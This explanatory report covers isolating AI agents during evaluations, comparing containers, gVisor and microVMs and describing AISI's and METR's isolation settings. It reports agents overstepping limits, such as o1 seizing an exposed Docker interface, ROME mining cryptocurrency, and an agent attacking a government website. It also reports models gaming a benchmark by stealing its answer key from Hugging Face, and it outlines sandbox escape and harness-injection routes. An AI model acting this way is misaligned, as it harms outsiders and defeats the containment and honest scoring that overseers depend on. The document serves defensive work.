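# Running untrusted code in AI evaluations: isolation, resource limits and the abuse of test platforms

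## What an AI evaluation runs, and what can go wrong

An AI evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can or will do. In most early evaluations of language models, the model answered questions and a program compared its answers with an answer key. Many current evaluations measure agents, AI models that act over many steps by running commands or using tools. An agent repairing a piece of software needs to run it, so the evaluator's machines execute code that no person has read. Engineers call such code untrusted and run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change, use up or contact. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) points out that AI researchers also use "sandbox" for simulators and supervised field trials, but in computer security it means a restriction on an untrusted program's permissions and resources.

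An attacker in an ordinary break-in starts by trying to get code onto someone else's machine. An agent evaluation skips this step because evaluators let the agent run code inside the sandbox by design, as Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. The remaining question is whether the agent can get out.

### One evaluation from start to finish

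An evaluator might give an agent a small software library with a bug in it and ask for a repair. The program that runs the test, called the harness, calls the model, passes the model's commands to the sandbox and collects the results. One harness is Inspect, open-source software published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Sandboxing*, a chapter of the Inspect manual, divides the work roughly as follows.

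1. The harness starts a fresh sandbox, copies the library's files into it and runs a setup script if the task has one. The sandbox is often a container made with Docker, the best-known software for the purpose. The code running so far is the evaluator's (the harness), the task author's (the setup script) and that of whoever packaged the container's image, the ready-made file system it starts from.
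2. The harness sends the task to the model, often on another company's servers. The model returns text, and part of that text may be a command, say one that runs the library's tests. At this stage the command is only a string of characters, and none of the model's code has run.
3. A tool, which is a small function that the evaluator wrote or chose, receives the command in the harness's own process and forwards it to the sandbox, where it executes. Now the model's code is running, together with the library's code and the code of any package that the command installs.
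4. The output goes back to the harness, which adds it to the model's input. Inspect keeps 10 megabytes of output by default. The built-in sandboxes cut off the beginning of anything longer and raise no error, so a program that expects complete data can go wrong quietly.
5. The harness and the model repeat this exchange until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit.
6. A scorer, again the evaluator's code in the harness process, grades the result. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a security exercise in which success means retrieving a hidden string, the scorer can simply compare two strings, and nothing of the model's runs. To grade the library it has to run tests on the repaired code, so it sends them to the sandbox. There the model's code runs a second time, in a place that the agent has been free to alter.
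7. The harness deletes the sandbox.

AISI warns that Inspect's tools, agents and scorers run in the harness even when a sandbox is declared, and that only the work they explicitly send to the sandbox runs there. A scorer that imported the agent's Python file directly would therefore run the model's code in the harness, alongside the credentials for the model provider and quite possibly the test answers.

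An evaluator can also give a container internet access by accident. If the evaluator supplies no Docker Compose file (the file that configures a set of containers), Inspect generates one that cuts the container off from the network. Supplying a file, perhaps only to set a memory cap, replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default. The container is therefore online unless the new file also disables networking. Even if it does, a web-search tool that runs in the harness still reaches the internet.

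### Where harmful code can come from

The model is the obvious source of harmful code, which it often writes by mistake. AISI says that commands which produce endless output or never finish "usually indicate an error by the model". In tests of hacking skill, the evaluator asks for attack code, so dangerous commands are what the test measures. An agent with a harmless task may also find an unplanned way to finish it, through a part of the test system that its evaluators overlooked.

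People can submit harmful code too. Competitions and public leaderboards grade programs and whole models from strangers, who may care more about getting the answer key or free use of the hardware than about their score. A submitted model can contain harmful code even though a model is essentially a large table of numbers, because some file formats for saving models, such as Python's pickle, can carry code that runs as soon as the grader loads the file.

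Packages and container images also bring in outside code. An agent that installs a package runs whatever code the publisher, or someone who broke into the publisher's account, put in it. A container image's version label can later point to different contents. For evaluators who want control over this, AISI suggests pinning the image's digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents, though they must then update the digest themselves to receive security fixes.

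Poisoned data works differently, because an agent reads data as text and may follow instructions it finds there. Marchand and colleagues cite research on this technique, indirect prompt injection, in which hostile input overrides an agent's instructions and leads it to misuse its tools. The model then issues a command chosen by whoever wrote the file.

Evaluators also rent machines from cloud providers, which may place several customers' work on one host, the machine on which sandboxes run. Singh and colleagues list leakage between these customers among the threats to sandboxes, along with attacks on the test apparatus and on the evidence it produces. For an evaluator, such attacks on the test can be worse than a breach, because a doctored log or score looks like a genuine one.

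### Five harms

The damage such code can do falls into five kinds.

- *Escape* means that code in a sandbox gains access beyond the sandbox's boundary. An agent with write access to a folder on the host could, for instance, change the configuration from which the next sandbox starts and give that sandbox more privileges.
- *Exhaustion of shared resources* means that one program uses so much CPU, memory, disk or time that others cannot work. A program that keeps claiming memory can crash every other test on its host.
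- *Theft of compute* means that someone or something uses the evaluator's machines for a purpose the evaluator did not choose. An agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency while it was in training.
- *Attacks on third parties* reach people who have nothing to do with the test. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.
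- *Exfiltration* means moving data out of a system without permission, whether test answers, credentials or private data. Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and used the answer key to their own benchmark, as the chief executive of the software company Coder recounts in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*.

Only an escape requires a hole in the sandbox. An agent can mine cryptocurrency, or attack a stranger's website over an open connection, without leaving its container, so a stronger container wouldn't prevent either. Caps on CPU, memory and time address resource exhaustion. Limits on egress, the network traffic leaving a sandbox, address most attacks on outsiders and much exfiltration. An escape can also be slow. NVIDIA advises blocking an agent from writing to configuration files anywhere, because some of them control programs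 that run outside the sandbox.

Controls also differ in how hard they are to bypass. Coder's chief executive describes a March 2026 taxonomy that grades them from 0 to 4. A grade 1 control, such as a setting for sending traffic through a particular server, works only if the program follows it. A program cannot bypass a grade 2 control from inside, but an operator can still reconfigure it. The operating system's kernel enforces a grade 3 control, and nobody can lift it once it applies.

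### The kernel, and the weak point that containers share

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and it controls the hardware, the files and the running programs, or processes. A program can do arithmetic on its own, but to open a file, send data over a network or start another program, it has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. The kernel checks the request and carries it out. Because the kernel has complete control of the machine, a mistake in how it handles one kind of system call can give that control to the calling program.

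A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine, though people often picture a small computer. CRA Guide, an online security handbook, describes containers as "just regular processes" with isolation and resource control. NCC Group, a security consultancy, identifies the Linux features that provide most of this isolation and control. Namespaces determine what the processes can see, so a container has its own process list, file system and network connections. Cgroups limit how much CPU and memory the processes use and how many they can start. Capabilities split the powers of root, the administrator account, into separate permissions, most of which the container software removes. Container software commonly adds a seccomp filter, which restricts the system calls the kernel will accept from these processes.

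The kernel enforces all of these restrictions, and every container on the host makes system calls to that same kernel. If one of the permitted calls has an exploitable flaw, code in a container can use the flaw to take over the kernel. The namespaces, caps and filters then no longer restrict that code or protect the other containers.

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and the program that simulates it is a hypervisor. Code that takes over the kernel inside a VM controls only the simulated computer and needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach the host. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, explains that kernels typically have a larger attack surface than hypervisors, which is why engineers generally consider containers the weaker form of isolation. Containers start faster and use less memory, since each VM has to start its own operating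 system and hold it in memory. MicroVMs, stripped-down virtual machines that start fast, narrow that gap. According to Marchand and colleagues, the largest companies that serve AI models typically rely on microVMs or on gVisor, Google's open-source sandbox with a substitute kernel, while much open-source agent software still runs in plain Docker containers for speed and compatibility.

How much to trust a plain container is a matter of judgement. In *Do Containers Still Contain?*, the container-security blogger raesene argues that, after a run of recent Linux flaws that let an ordinary user gain administrator powers, anyone who might have an attacker running code in a container should assume that the attacker can break out. This is a personal opinion without supporting measurements. AISI keeps Docker as a built-in option in Inspect, but leaves evaluators responsible for security updates and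 warns that "a capable model may get root in its container".

Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, cites a post by the security firm Trail of Bits about OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber. The model succeeded so often that the firm concluded an off-the-shelf VM is not enough to contain an agent with modern hacking skills. Part of the reason is that even a harmless feature such as a display adds code for the agent to attack. This affects general-purpose VMs more than microVMs, which leave out most such devices.

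### The o1 episode of 2024, and the advice since

A boundary can fail because of a wrong setting, even if the software has no flaws. Docker has a management interface through which administrators start and inspect containers, and anyone who can use it more or less controls the host. In 2024 OpenAI ran its model o1 through a CTF evaluation on a host where a wrong setting had left that interface exposed. OpenAI disclosed the episode in o1's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests. As Marchand and colleagues retell it, the model explored the network, found the interface, and used it to start containers and read protected files.

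Docker carried out valid requests, so even a perfect kernel would have made no difference. Security engineers call this kind of error a misconfiguration, a wrong or missing setting that weakens a boundary. Either keeping the interface off any network that a sandbox can reach or requiring a credential to use it would have closed the route.

The evaluators had asked the model to hack, and it did, but in a place they had not intended. This is decent evidence that a capable agent will use whatever it can reach while doing its task, but weak evidence that the model wanted to escape. Marchand and colleagues call the behaviour dual-use. An agent that notices its tools and surroundings does its tasks better, but the same ability makes an escape possible when its goals are wrong or someone has subverted its instructions.

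By the summer of 2026 the incidents were larger, and official advice followed. On 20 August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim recommendations for organisations that run autonomous agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports its warning that agents may discover configuration weaknesses or vulnerabilities in the controls around them, much as o1 had done two years earlier. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC advised organisations to use several layers of isolation and check their configurations regularly. Such checks can find an exposed management interface.

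The agency also recommended separating the place where the agent's code runs from the supporting infrastructure and from the servers that run the model. In an evaluation, these are the sandbox, the harness and the model provider. Network access should be off by default, with an allowlist of the destinations a task needs. Telling an agent in its prompt to stay in the sandbox can supplement these measures but not replace them. Monitoring cannot replace them either. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, said in an NCSC statement on the evaluation incidents that detection after the fact "will not be enough". This is clear when an agent attacks an outsider's server, since logging the attack does not undo it.

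The NCSC set out a scale of isolation for the machines, which Turner summarises. It ranges from running the agent alongside other work with no isolation to giving it dedicated hardware. Few evaluators could give each of several thousand test runs its own computer, so most practical choices lie in between: a container, gVisor, a microVM, or one kind of sandbox inside another. Marchand and colleagues built their benchmark with a container inside a virtual machine. An agent that breaks out of the container finds the hidden string in the virtual machine, which still separates it from the host where the harness runs.

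## gVisor: a second kernel between the code and the machine

Google's gVisor aims to provide most of the protection of a virtual machine with overhead closer to that of a container. It puts a substitute kernel between the untrusted program and the host, and this kernel runs on the host as an ordinary process. Google runs some of its own services on gVisor. An evaluator who already uses Docker can switch by changing a setting, because gVisor can replace runc, the program that normally starts Docker's containers.

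### The Sentry, the Gofer and the network stack

Google calls the substitute kernel the Sentry. Its engineers rewrote from scratch, in Go, the parts of Linux that programs deal with: system calls, memory management, file systems, processes and networking. Using Go helps security because Linux is written mostly in C, where a small mistake can let a program write to memory it should not touch, and Go prevents most errors of that kind.

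gVisor's introduction for security researchers gives a simple example. A program in the sandbox requests its own process number. The Sentry looks the number up in a table it keeps of the sandbox's processes and returns it, without making any system call to the host. Other requests do need the host. If one sandboxed process is waiting for data from another, the Sentry may have to make a host call that suspends a thread until the data arrive. Even then the Sentry composes its own call, so the program cannot choose the exact arguments that reach the host kernel.

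A Linux feature therefore does not exist inside the sandbox until someone writes it for the Sentry. Having its own kernel also makes gVisor easy to recognise. The kernel log inside the sandbox contains jokes such as "Committing treasure map to memory", and an agent can read it.

The Gofer is a separate process that runs outside the sandbox with slightly more privileges and manages access to files. It dates from Google's internal use, where sandboxed programs needed files from remote storage that required credentials. gVisor's designers assume an attacker may take over the Sentry because it runs so close to the untrusted program, so they gave the credentials to the Gofer instead.

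The Sentry includes its own network stack, the code that turns a program's connections into packets. It sends finished packets through a virtual network card and, unless an operator chooses otherwise, cannot open a network connection through the host's networking code. The stack does not itself restrict where packets go. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, whoever configures the container is responsible for network rules, and the host's cgroups cap CPU and memory. An agent with open internet access can therefore misuse it as easily from a gVisor sandbox as from a plain container.

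The last part is a seccomp filter on the Sentry. An attacker who exploits a flaw to take control of the Sentry can still make only a short list of host calls, mostly for timers, signals and files that are already open. The filter blocks calls that start a new program on the host or connect to another machine. To escape, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the host's Linux kernel, that the allowed calls can trigger. The Sentry and the Linux kernel share no code, so the same flaw is unlikely to be in both.

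### How the Sentry receives a system call

The program in the sandbox runs directly on the processor, at full speed, until it makes a system call. gVisor then has to stop the call from taking effect in the host kernel and hand it to the Sentry. gVisor supports two ways of doing this, which its developers call platforms.

Systrap has been gVisor's default platform since mid-2023. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) explains how it works. gVisor puts a very strict seccomp filter on the program's threads, so when a thread attempts a system call, the host kernel sends it a signal instead of carrying out the call. A signal interrupts a process and makes it run a prepared piece of code, the handler. gVisor's handler copies the details of the call into memory it shares with the Sentry, which then carries out the call.

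Delivering a signal for every system call takes time, so Systrap tries to do it only once for each place in the program that makes a call. On x86 processors, most programs make system calls with the same two instructions, which occupy seven bytes, just enough for one jump instruction. After the first signal, gVisor overwrites the pair with a jump to its own code, so later calls from that place reach the Sentry without a signal. Systrap did not have this shortcut on ARM processors when Bogomolov wrote.

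The other platform, KVM, uses the processor's support for virtual machines to intercept calls, though it simulates no hardware devices. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends it for physical machines. Inside a rented cloud VM it usually runs slower than Systrap, and some providers do not allow virtualisation within a VM. A practical reason to choose gVisor over microVMs is that Systrap runs on nearly any Linux machine, including an ordinary cloud VM, while microVMs need the same processor support as KVM.

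### One file read in three sandboxes

Suppose an agent's Python script reads a data file from the container's image. Under the current defaults described in gVisor's *Filesystem*, the read works as follows.

1. Before any untrusted code runs, the Gofer opens the container's file tree and passes the Sentry a file descriptor for it. A file descriptor is the number by which a process refers to a file or folder that is already open.
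2. The script makes a system call to open the file. Systrap intercepts the call and the Sentry receives the request.
3. The Sentry checks the overlay, a writable layer that holds everything the sandbox has changed, which keeps the original image intact. The script has not changed this file, so the Sentry has to fetch it from the image on the host's disk.
4. The Sentry makes its own host call to open the file, starting from the Gofer's descriptor. Its filter accepts the call only with an option that forbids following symbolic links, which are pointers that could lead out of the tree.
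5. The script makes a second call, to read. The Sentry reads the data through the host kernel, puts them in the script's memory and returns the number of bytes.

In an ordinary Docker container, the script's two calls go straight to the host kernel. The kernel checks them against the container's seccomp filter, finds the file within the container's view of the disk and copies out the data. This is the shortest route, but the host kernel has to process a path and options chosen by untrusted code.

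Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services develops, runs the script in a microVM, where its calls go to a complete Linux kernel. The microVM has its own file system on a virtual disk. If its kernel still has the data in memory from a recent read, it returns them without involving the host. Otherwise it requests a block from the virtual disk. The processor then leaves the microVM, and the Firecracker process on the host reads the matching part of the file that holds the disk's contents. The host kernel handles a request for some bytes at some position in that file and never receives the name of the file the script wanted.

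The microVM may therefore hold a second copy of data that the host already has in memory, which wastes memory but can make repeated reads fast. The Sentry leaves more of this caching to the host, so it uses less memory but makes more host calls.

### Five products on one host

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products that run code for AI agents in *AI Code Sandboxes*. They installed all five on the same physical server and Linux version and started each sandbox with its default settings. Three products use microVMs: e2b (built on Firecracker), microsandbox (on the libkrun library) and arrakis (on Cloud Hypervisor). The fourth is gVisor, and the fifth, Daytona, uses containers.

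| Product | Isolation | Host system calls its filter permits | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host details visible, of 28 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | substitute kernel | 84 | 5 | 2 |
| e2b | Firecracker microVM | 55 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | libkrun microVM | no filter | 11 | 0 |
| Daytona | container in privileged mode | no filter | 11 | 10 |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor microVM | filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 12 | 1 |

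The figures 84 and 55 count the calls an attacker could make to the host after taking over the Sentry or the Firecracker process. Docker's default filter lets the untrusted program itself make 361 calls without conditions. Daytona starts its containers in privileged mode, which turns off that filter and several other protections. Its score of 11 is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary Docker container, which would presumably do better.

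Andronchik and Lokhmakov also recorded the host calls that each product made while it ran a short Python program a hundred times. The Sentry used 41 different calls and made about 1.3 million. Firecracker used 13 and made about 17,000, because the kernel in the microVM handled most of the program's requests itself. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn against treating the totals as a measure of safety, because the variety of calls matters more to an attacker than their number.

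Daytona exposed ten details about the host, including its processor model and the serial numbers of its disks. gVisor exposed two, the host's total memory and the machine's product name. Such details help an attacker identify the machine and the flaws it might have, but they do not provide a way to escape the sandbox.

### Reachable features and exploitable ones

The study tested 14 Linux features that attackers have used before, each linked to a family of known flaws. They include io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, and bpf, which lets a program load small pieces of code into the kernel. For each feature, the study checked whether a request from inside the sandbox reached the relevant code.

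A request reaching kernel code is little evidence by itself that an attacker could exploit that code. A kernel with every known flaw fixed passes the request along just as an unpatched one does. The attacker needs a flaw in the running version of the code and whatever else the exploit depends on, such as a privilege that the sandbox may have removed.

It also matters which kernel the request reaches. In Daytona it is the host's own kernel, so a working exploit would give the attacker the host. In e2b it is the kernel inside the microVM, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through Firecracker. The study's count does not distinguish between these cases, so the gap between e2b's 7 and Daytona's 11 understates the difference between them, and the gap between gVisor's 5 and e2b's 7 is weak evidence that gVisor is harder to escape. The 12 for arrakis comes partly from a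 setting that lets programs in the microVM start their own virtual machines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov confirmed that this interface responded but did not create a machine through it. They do not rank the products overall.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's threat model is single-tenant, meaning that one operator runs untrusted code on its own machines and is the only party at risk. This fits an evaluation team that runs its own agent on its own servers. It does not fit a public competition or a company that rents sandboxes to many customers, because those operators must also protect users from each other. The study leaves out attacks by one customer on another, attacks on the software that hands out the sandboxes, and side channels, where a program infers secrets from the behavior of the shared processor, such as small differences in timing. It cites work by Weissman and colleagues, who found a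 side-channel attack that leaked data between Firecracker microVMs. gVisor offers no general protection against side channels either, since the program uses the processor directly. Operators of shared platforms have to rely on processor and kernel updates, or put different customers on different hardware.

### Old versions of fixed software

The makers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc usually publish a security fix on the day they disclose the flaw. Products built on them can take far longer to adopt the fix, because a product typically stays on one version of its engine until someone changes the setting. By 21 May 2026, the self-hosted version of e2b had used the same Firecracker build for 399 days, leaving a serious flaw open 44 days after Firecracker's developers had fixed it. arrakis had kept one version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, while Cloud Hypervisor's developers published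 twelve newer releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. Nobody outside e2b can see which Firecracker version its cloud service runs.

Daytona, which had the weakest isolation of the five, was up to date because its normal installation takes runc from a current release of Docker. gVisor was also current, since it is both the product and the engine. An evaluator can therefore choose a strong kind of sandbox and still run one with a published vulnerability. Checking for this takes little work. Someone on the team has to find the engine's version number, which may be buried in an installation script, and compare it with the latest release.

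gVisor has a version problem of a different sort. Its developers tend to fix a flaw, release the fix and only much later request an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of software flaws. For the four flaws since 2023, the fix was available between 165 and 458 days before the entry. Evaluators who update regularly benefit from this. Those who stay on an old release to keep their results comparable get no public warning that the release is unsafe until more than a year may have passed.

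### gVisor's record of flaws

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted published flaws for the two years to 20 May 2026.

| Engine | Flaws | Of these, a possible way to the host |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 |
| runc | 4 | 4 |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 |

Two of gVisor's three flaws came from weak random numbers in the network stack and could reveal information about the host, including its local address and an identifier that stays the same until the next restart. Developers were still making repairs in April 2026, when they replaced the weak generator in five more places. The third involved the privileges attached to program files and could give a program more power inside the sandbox. The only recorded escape from gVisor was in 2018, when a gap in the Sentry's filter let it rename files on the host.

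Both Firecracker flaws date from 2026. One let code in the microVM corrupt the memory of the Firecracker process, although nobody has published a complete escape that uses it. The other was in the helper program that confines Firecracker and could lead to files on the host being overwritten. Firecracker's flaws from before 2021 included one that could disrupt the host and another that might have allowed an escape.

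These numbers are too small for the order of the engines to mean much, and they also depend on how hard people look for flaws. gVisor undergoes continuous public fuzzing, in which a program sends huge numbers of odd requests to see which cause errors. Fuzzing can find a flaw early enough that it never gets a catalogue entry, so the developers have surely fixed more than the three flaws counted. Firecracker's public code includes no fuzzer, though Amazon may well run one privately. libkrun has no published flaws and no fuzzer, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov rightly treat its count of zero as missing information.

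The Linux kernel had about 3,500 entries in the same two years. Most are irrelevant to a sandbox, but a plain container is exposed to every flaw that an ordinary program can trigger. One example is CVE-2026-31431, a flaw in Linux's cryptography code that let a local user gain privileges. In a microVM, it affects only the inner kernel. It largely doesn't affect gVisor, because the Sentry does not pass that kind of request to the host. The strongest argument for any second kernel is that evaluators who rely on plain containers have to patch each such flaw on the host before an agent exploits it.

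### Where gVisor slows programs or breaks them

gVisor does not slow down calculation, because the program's instructions run directly on the processor. gVisor's *Performance Guide* also reports no slowdown in reading and writing memory once it is mapped. System calls, small file operations and network traffic are slower. The guide's charts overstate the slowdown for current users, because the developers made most of them with ptrace, an older and much slower way of intercepting system calls that they no longer support.

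File access improved most in 2023, when the developers let the Sentry open files itself, as in step 4 above, instead of sending each request to the Gofer. According to gVisor (2023), looking up a file's properties became more than twice as fast, and a set of realistic workloads took 12% less time. The change weakened security somewhat, because the Sentry's filter now has to permit the calls that open files, and the Sentry needs the Gofer's power to bypass file permissions. If an attacker controls the Sentry, containment depends more on Linux's own separation of file systems. Operators can turn the feature off to restore the stricter arrangement.

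Engineers at the Chinese payments company Ant reported in a gVisor (2021) post that the overhead was below 1% for 70% of their applications and below 3% for another 25%. They had worked hard to remove bottlenecks, and business software in steady operation incurs less overhead under gVisor than an agent that keeps building and testing code. Disk measurements are especially hard to trust. *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026) reports that gVisor ran five to six times faster than a plain container on a disk benchmark. Junior could not reproduce the relative speeds in gVisor's own guide, and first suspected the overlay, which can change where the data go.

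Bogomolov's benchmarks are a useful guide to which evaluations gVisor slows most. Compiling a large C++ library is among the worst cases because it involves so many file operations. Redis, a database that does a little work for each of many network requests, is another. Training a model on the CPU and converting video slow down much less, because training is mostly calculation and video conversion makes hardly any system calls. By this measure, coding evaluations are the most affected, because agents install packages, compile programs and run test suites over thousands of small files. Tests that start web servers or databases come next. Mathematical and data-analysis tasks should hardly change.

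Compatibility can matter more than speed, since a program that fails only under gVisor makes the agent look worse than it is. The best evidence comes from engineers at Tencent, who ran 74,379 test cases from ten coding datasets in both gVisor and plain containers and described the work on gVisor's blog in April 2026. These are the pass rates for some of the datasets, before and after the engineers fixed the problems they found.

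| Dataset | Cases | Plain container | gVisor before repairs | gVisor after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100% | 99.60% | 100% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

Overall gVisor ended slightly ahead, and Tencent's engineers conclude that switching reduces correctness very little. gVisor did better than plain containers on four of the datasets, probably because some tests pass or fail at random, and these gains cancel losses elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench 2, two of the 89 tasks still failed, a difference of more than two percentage points, which is enough to change the order of models with similar scores. The comparison with plain containers is necessary because 13% of cases failed even there, and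 an evaluator who tried only gVisor might blame it for all of those failures.

The causes varied. The Sentry lacked some system calls and some of the special files through which Linux reports its settings. Some builds had race conditions, where one step finishes in time for the next only by chance, and gVisor's slower system calls exposed them more often. The problems clustered in a few software projects, so one repair sometimes fixed hundreds of cases.

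One bug would not have shown up in any check of pass rates. Tencent noticed that its machines were unusually busy and traced this to tmux, a terminal program that ran in every agent's container. tmux uses a system call named poll to wait for activity. gVisor changed part of the request that it should have left unchanged, so tmux looped instead of waiting. It used 96.6% of a processor core, compared with practically none in a plain container. An agent with a limited share of the processor would have lost much of it to this loop.

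A few tests cannot run under gVisor. A program that requires io_uring gets an error indicating that the feature doesn't exist. A hacking exercise based on a Linux kernel flaw would be pointless because the agent would be attacking gVisor's kernel instead of Linux.

### Graphics processors

Many evaluations need a graphics processor (GPU), for example when an agent has to train a model. The Sentry never passes a program's requests to the host, except those meant for the GPU. NVIDIA's driver, the software through which Linux controls the card, is large and changes often, and Google has not rewritten it. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a component called nvproxy, which copies the requests a program makes to the driver, adjusts some details such as memory addresses, and sends them to the real driver on the host.

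The Sentry's filter lets a program call only the driver functions that gVisor supports, which are listed separately for each supported version of the driver. By default the program can use the functions for calculation and basic management, and an operator has to switch on those for graphics and video. The program can't reach flaws in unlisted functions, but gVisor gives no protection against flaws in the listed ones, which could let an attacker go from the sandbox to the host's kernel in one step. gVisor also doesn't check the card's memory transfers. The developers tell users to keep the driver up to date whether or not they use gVisor. gVisor still protects against flaws elsewhere in Linux.

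gVisor supports only specific GPU driver versions, and forcing an older one can bring back flaws that have already been fixed. Evaluators who run GPU tests therefore have to update gVisor and the driver together.

With a virtual machine, the operator can give the sandbox a whole GPU. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes this for Docker's sandboxes. The host gives up control of the GPU and the software in the sandbox drives it directly, so the host's NVIDIA driver is no longer exposed to attack. But nothing else can use the GPU at the same time, so ten simultaneous tests need ten GPUs. Docker still calls the feature experimental. For evaluators with few GPUs, gVisor's shared driver is often the only affordable option, and a sensible precaution is to give GPU access only to the tests that need it.

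### Large numbers of sandboxes

gVisor's main attraction for AI developers is that they can start a great many sandboxes without renting physical servers. Tencent runs millions of them a day to train agents, a process that needs much the same machinery as testing them. Its engineers preferred gVisor to microVMs because it works in ordinary cloud VMs and fits the container tools they already had.

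Google uses gVisor in Agent Sandbox, an extension for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Agent Sandbox gives each agent a separate sandbox that can keep its files between tasks. The developers of Ray, a framework for spreading Python programs over many computers, report starting 100,000 gVisor sandboxes in 20 seconds. This vendor's figure covers only start-up, and a coding benchmark would spend far more time installing packages and running tests.

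Some organisations use or allow alternatives to gVisor. OpenAI moved to microVMs after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute's toolkit lets evaluators choose the isolation to suit each test. There is little evidence on how well gVisor contains a capable agent. The benchmark by Marchand and colleagues measures escapes only from Docker-type containers, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov knew of no equivalent test for gVisor or Firecracker as of May 2026.

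## The UK AI Security Institute's toolkit for choosing an isolation level

In August 2025 AISI released software and guidance to help evaluators decide which tests need containers, gVisor or virtual machines. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the sandboxes available until then had gaps. For example, one might run Python code securely but give the agent no internet access or file system, which many realistic tasks need. The toolkit consists of three plugins, which connect Inspect to three kinds of sandbox, and a written procedure, called a protocol, for working out how much isolation a test needs.

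### Why the harness stays outside

Some agent software runs entirely inside its sandbox, including the program that calls the model. That program needs a network connection and a credential for the model provider, and the agent's commands may be able to use both. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in. The sandbox needs neither, so an evaluator can cut it off from the network completely and the test still works.

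This separation also makes sandboxes interchangeable. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* explains that a developer can connect a new kind of sandbox to Inspect by writing a few functions that start it, run a command in it, read and write its files, and delete it.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has built an evaluation platform called Hawk on top of Inspect. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how Hawk keeps the model provider's key out of even the runner, the trusted process that contains the harness. The runner holds a token for a proxy that passes its requests on to the provider. Someone who broke into the runner would get this token, which soon expires.

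The main remaining risk is that an agent breaks into the runner, because the harness has to read whatever comes back from the sandbox. UK AISI warned that agents might in future use injection attacks to reach Inspect's own Python code, and wrote that it was considering mitigations. For example, if a scorer loads a results file in the pickle format, the file could run the agent's code in the harness.

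The harness can also do things for the agent that the agent's own account can't. If the sandbox's default user is root, a tool that reads files on request can open a file of hidden tests and return the contents, even if the agent's account can't open it. AISI tells tool authors to specify the agent's account whenever a tool reads or writes for the agent, because Inspect does not do this automatically.

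An agent that took over the harness would gain much more access than it had in the sandbox. METR's runner, for example, has open internet access so that it can install packages and call the model. METR's *Isolation Levels* assumes that a task's code in the runner may be hostile, so the computer cluster itself checks every container the runner tries to start. It acknowledges that a compromised runner could still change the network rules of its own sandboxes.

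### Three axes and their settings

UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping to the host or damaging it. Network isolation controls the model's contact with other systems, including the internet. Inspect, its plugins and METR's platform offer settings that roughly match these axes.

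| Axis | Settings, from loosest to tightest |
|---|---|
| Tooling | any shell command; one narrow function, such as listing a folder; no tools |
| Host | no isolation; ordinary container; gVisor; virtual machine |
| Network | whole internet; named hosts; other containers in the same test; nothing |

The loosest host setting is an Inspect option called "local", which runs the agent's commands in the same file system as the harness. UK AISI says to use it only when the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox. METR blocks it everywhere because the agent could read the runner's credentials.

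A choice on one axis can undo a choice on another. Some model providers offer web search or code execution that runs on the provider's servers. An evaluator who switches off the sandbox's network but enables the provider's web search still gives the model internet access. METR advises treating such tools as network access and leaving them off in high-risk tests.

METR combines the host and network axes into two levels. At the standard level, a sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task's own files determine what it can contact. At the strict level, containers run without special privileges, on gVisor or a microVM, and can reach only the destinations listed by the person running the evaluation. A task that someone else wrote can therefore open its own internet connection at the standard level but not at the strict one.

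At the strict level, an evaluator who needs a GPU has to allow an exception explicitly, and the container that uses the GPU then shares the host's kernel. gVisor can share a GPU, but METR's platform does not offer GPU access through any of its stronger sandboxes.

### Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox

The Docker Compose plugin is the simplest to start with. It runs tests in ordinary containers on one machine. The network is off unless the evaluator supplies their own configuration file. Inspect blocks any shared folder that would let the container write to the host, though an evaluator can override this.

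The Kubernetes plugin spreads containers over a cluster of machines and can start and stop them as demand changes. AISI designed it for its own infrastructure. UK AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* says that organisations with a different cluster may have to adapt it. On METR's platform, which uses this plugin, a sandbox with no network settings can reach only the cluster's name server and the other containers in the same test.

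A Docker Compose file with no network setting therefore gives the container internet access under plain Docker but none on METR's platform. An evaluator who moves a task from Docker to METR's platform may see package installations fail, which is easy to notice. Moving a task the other way gives it internet access without causing any failure, so the evaluator may not notice the change.

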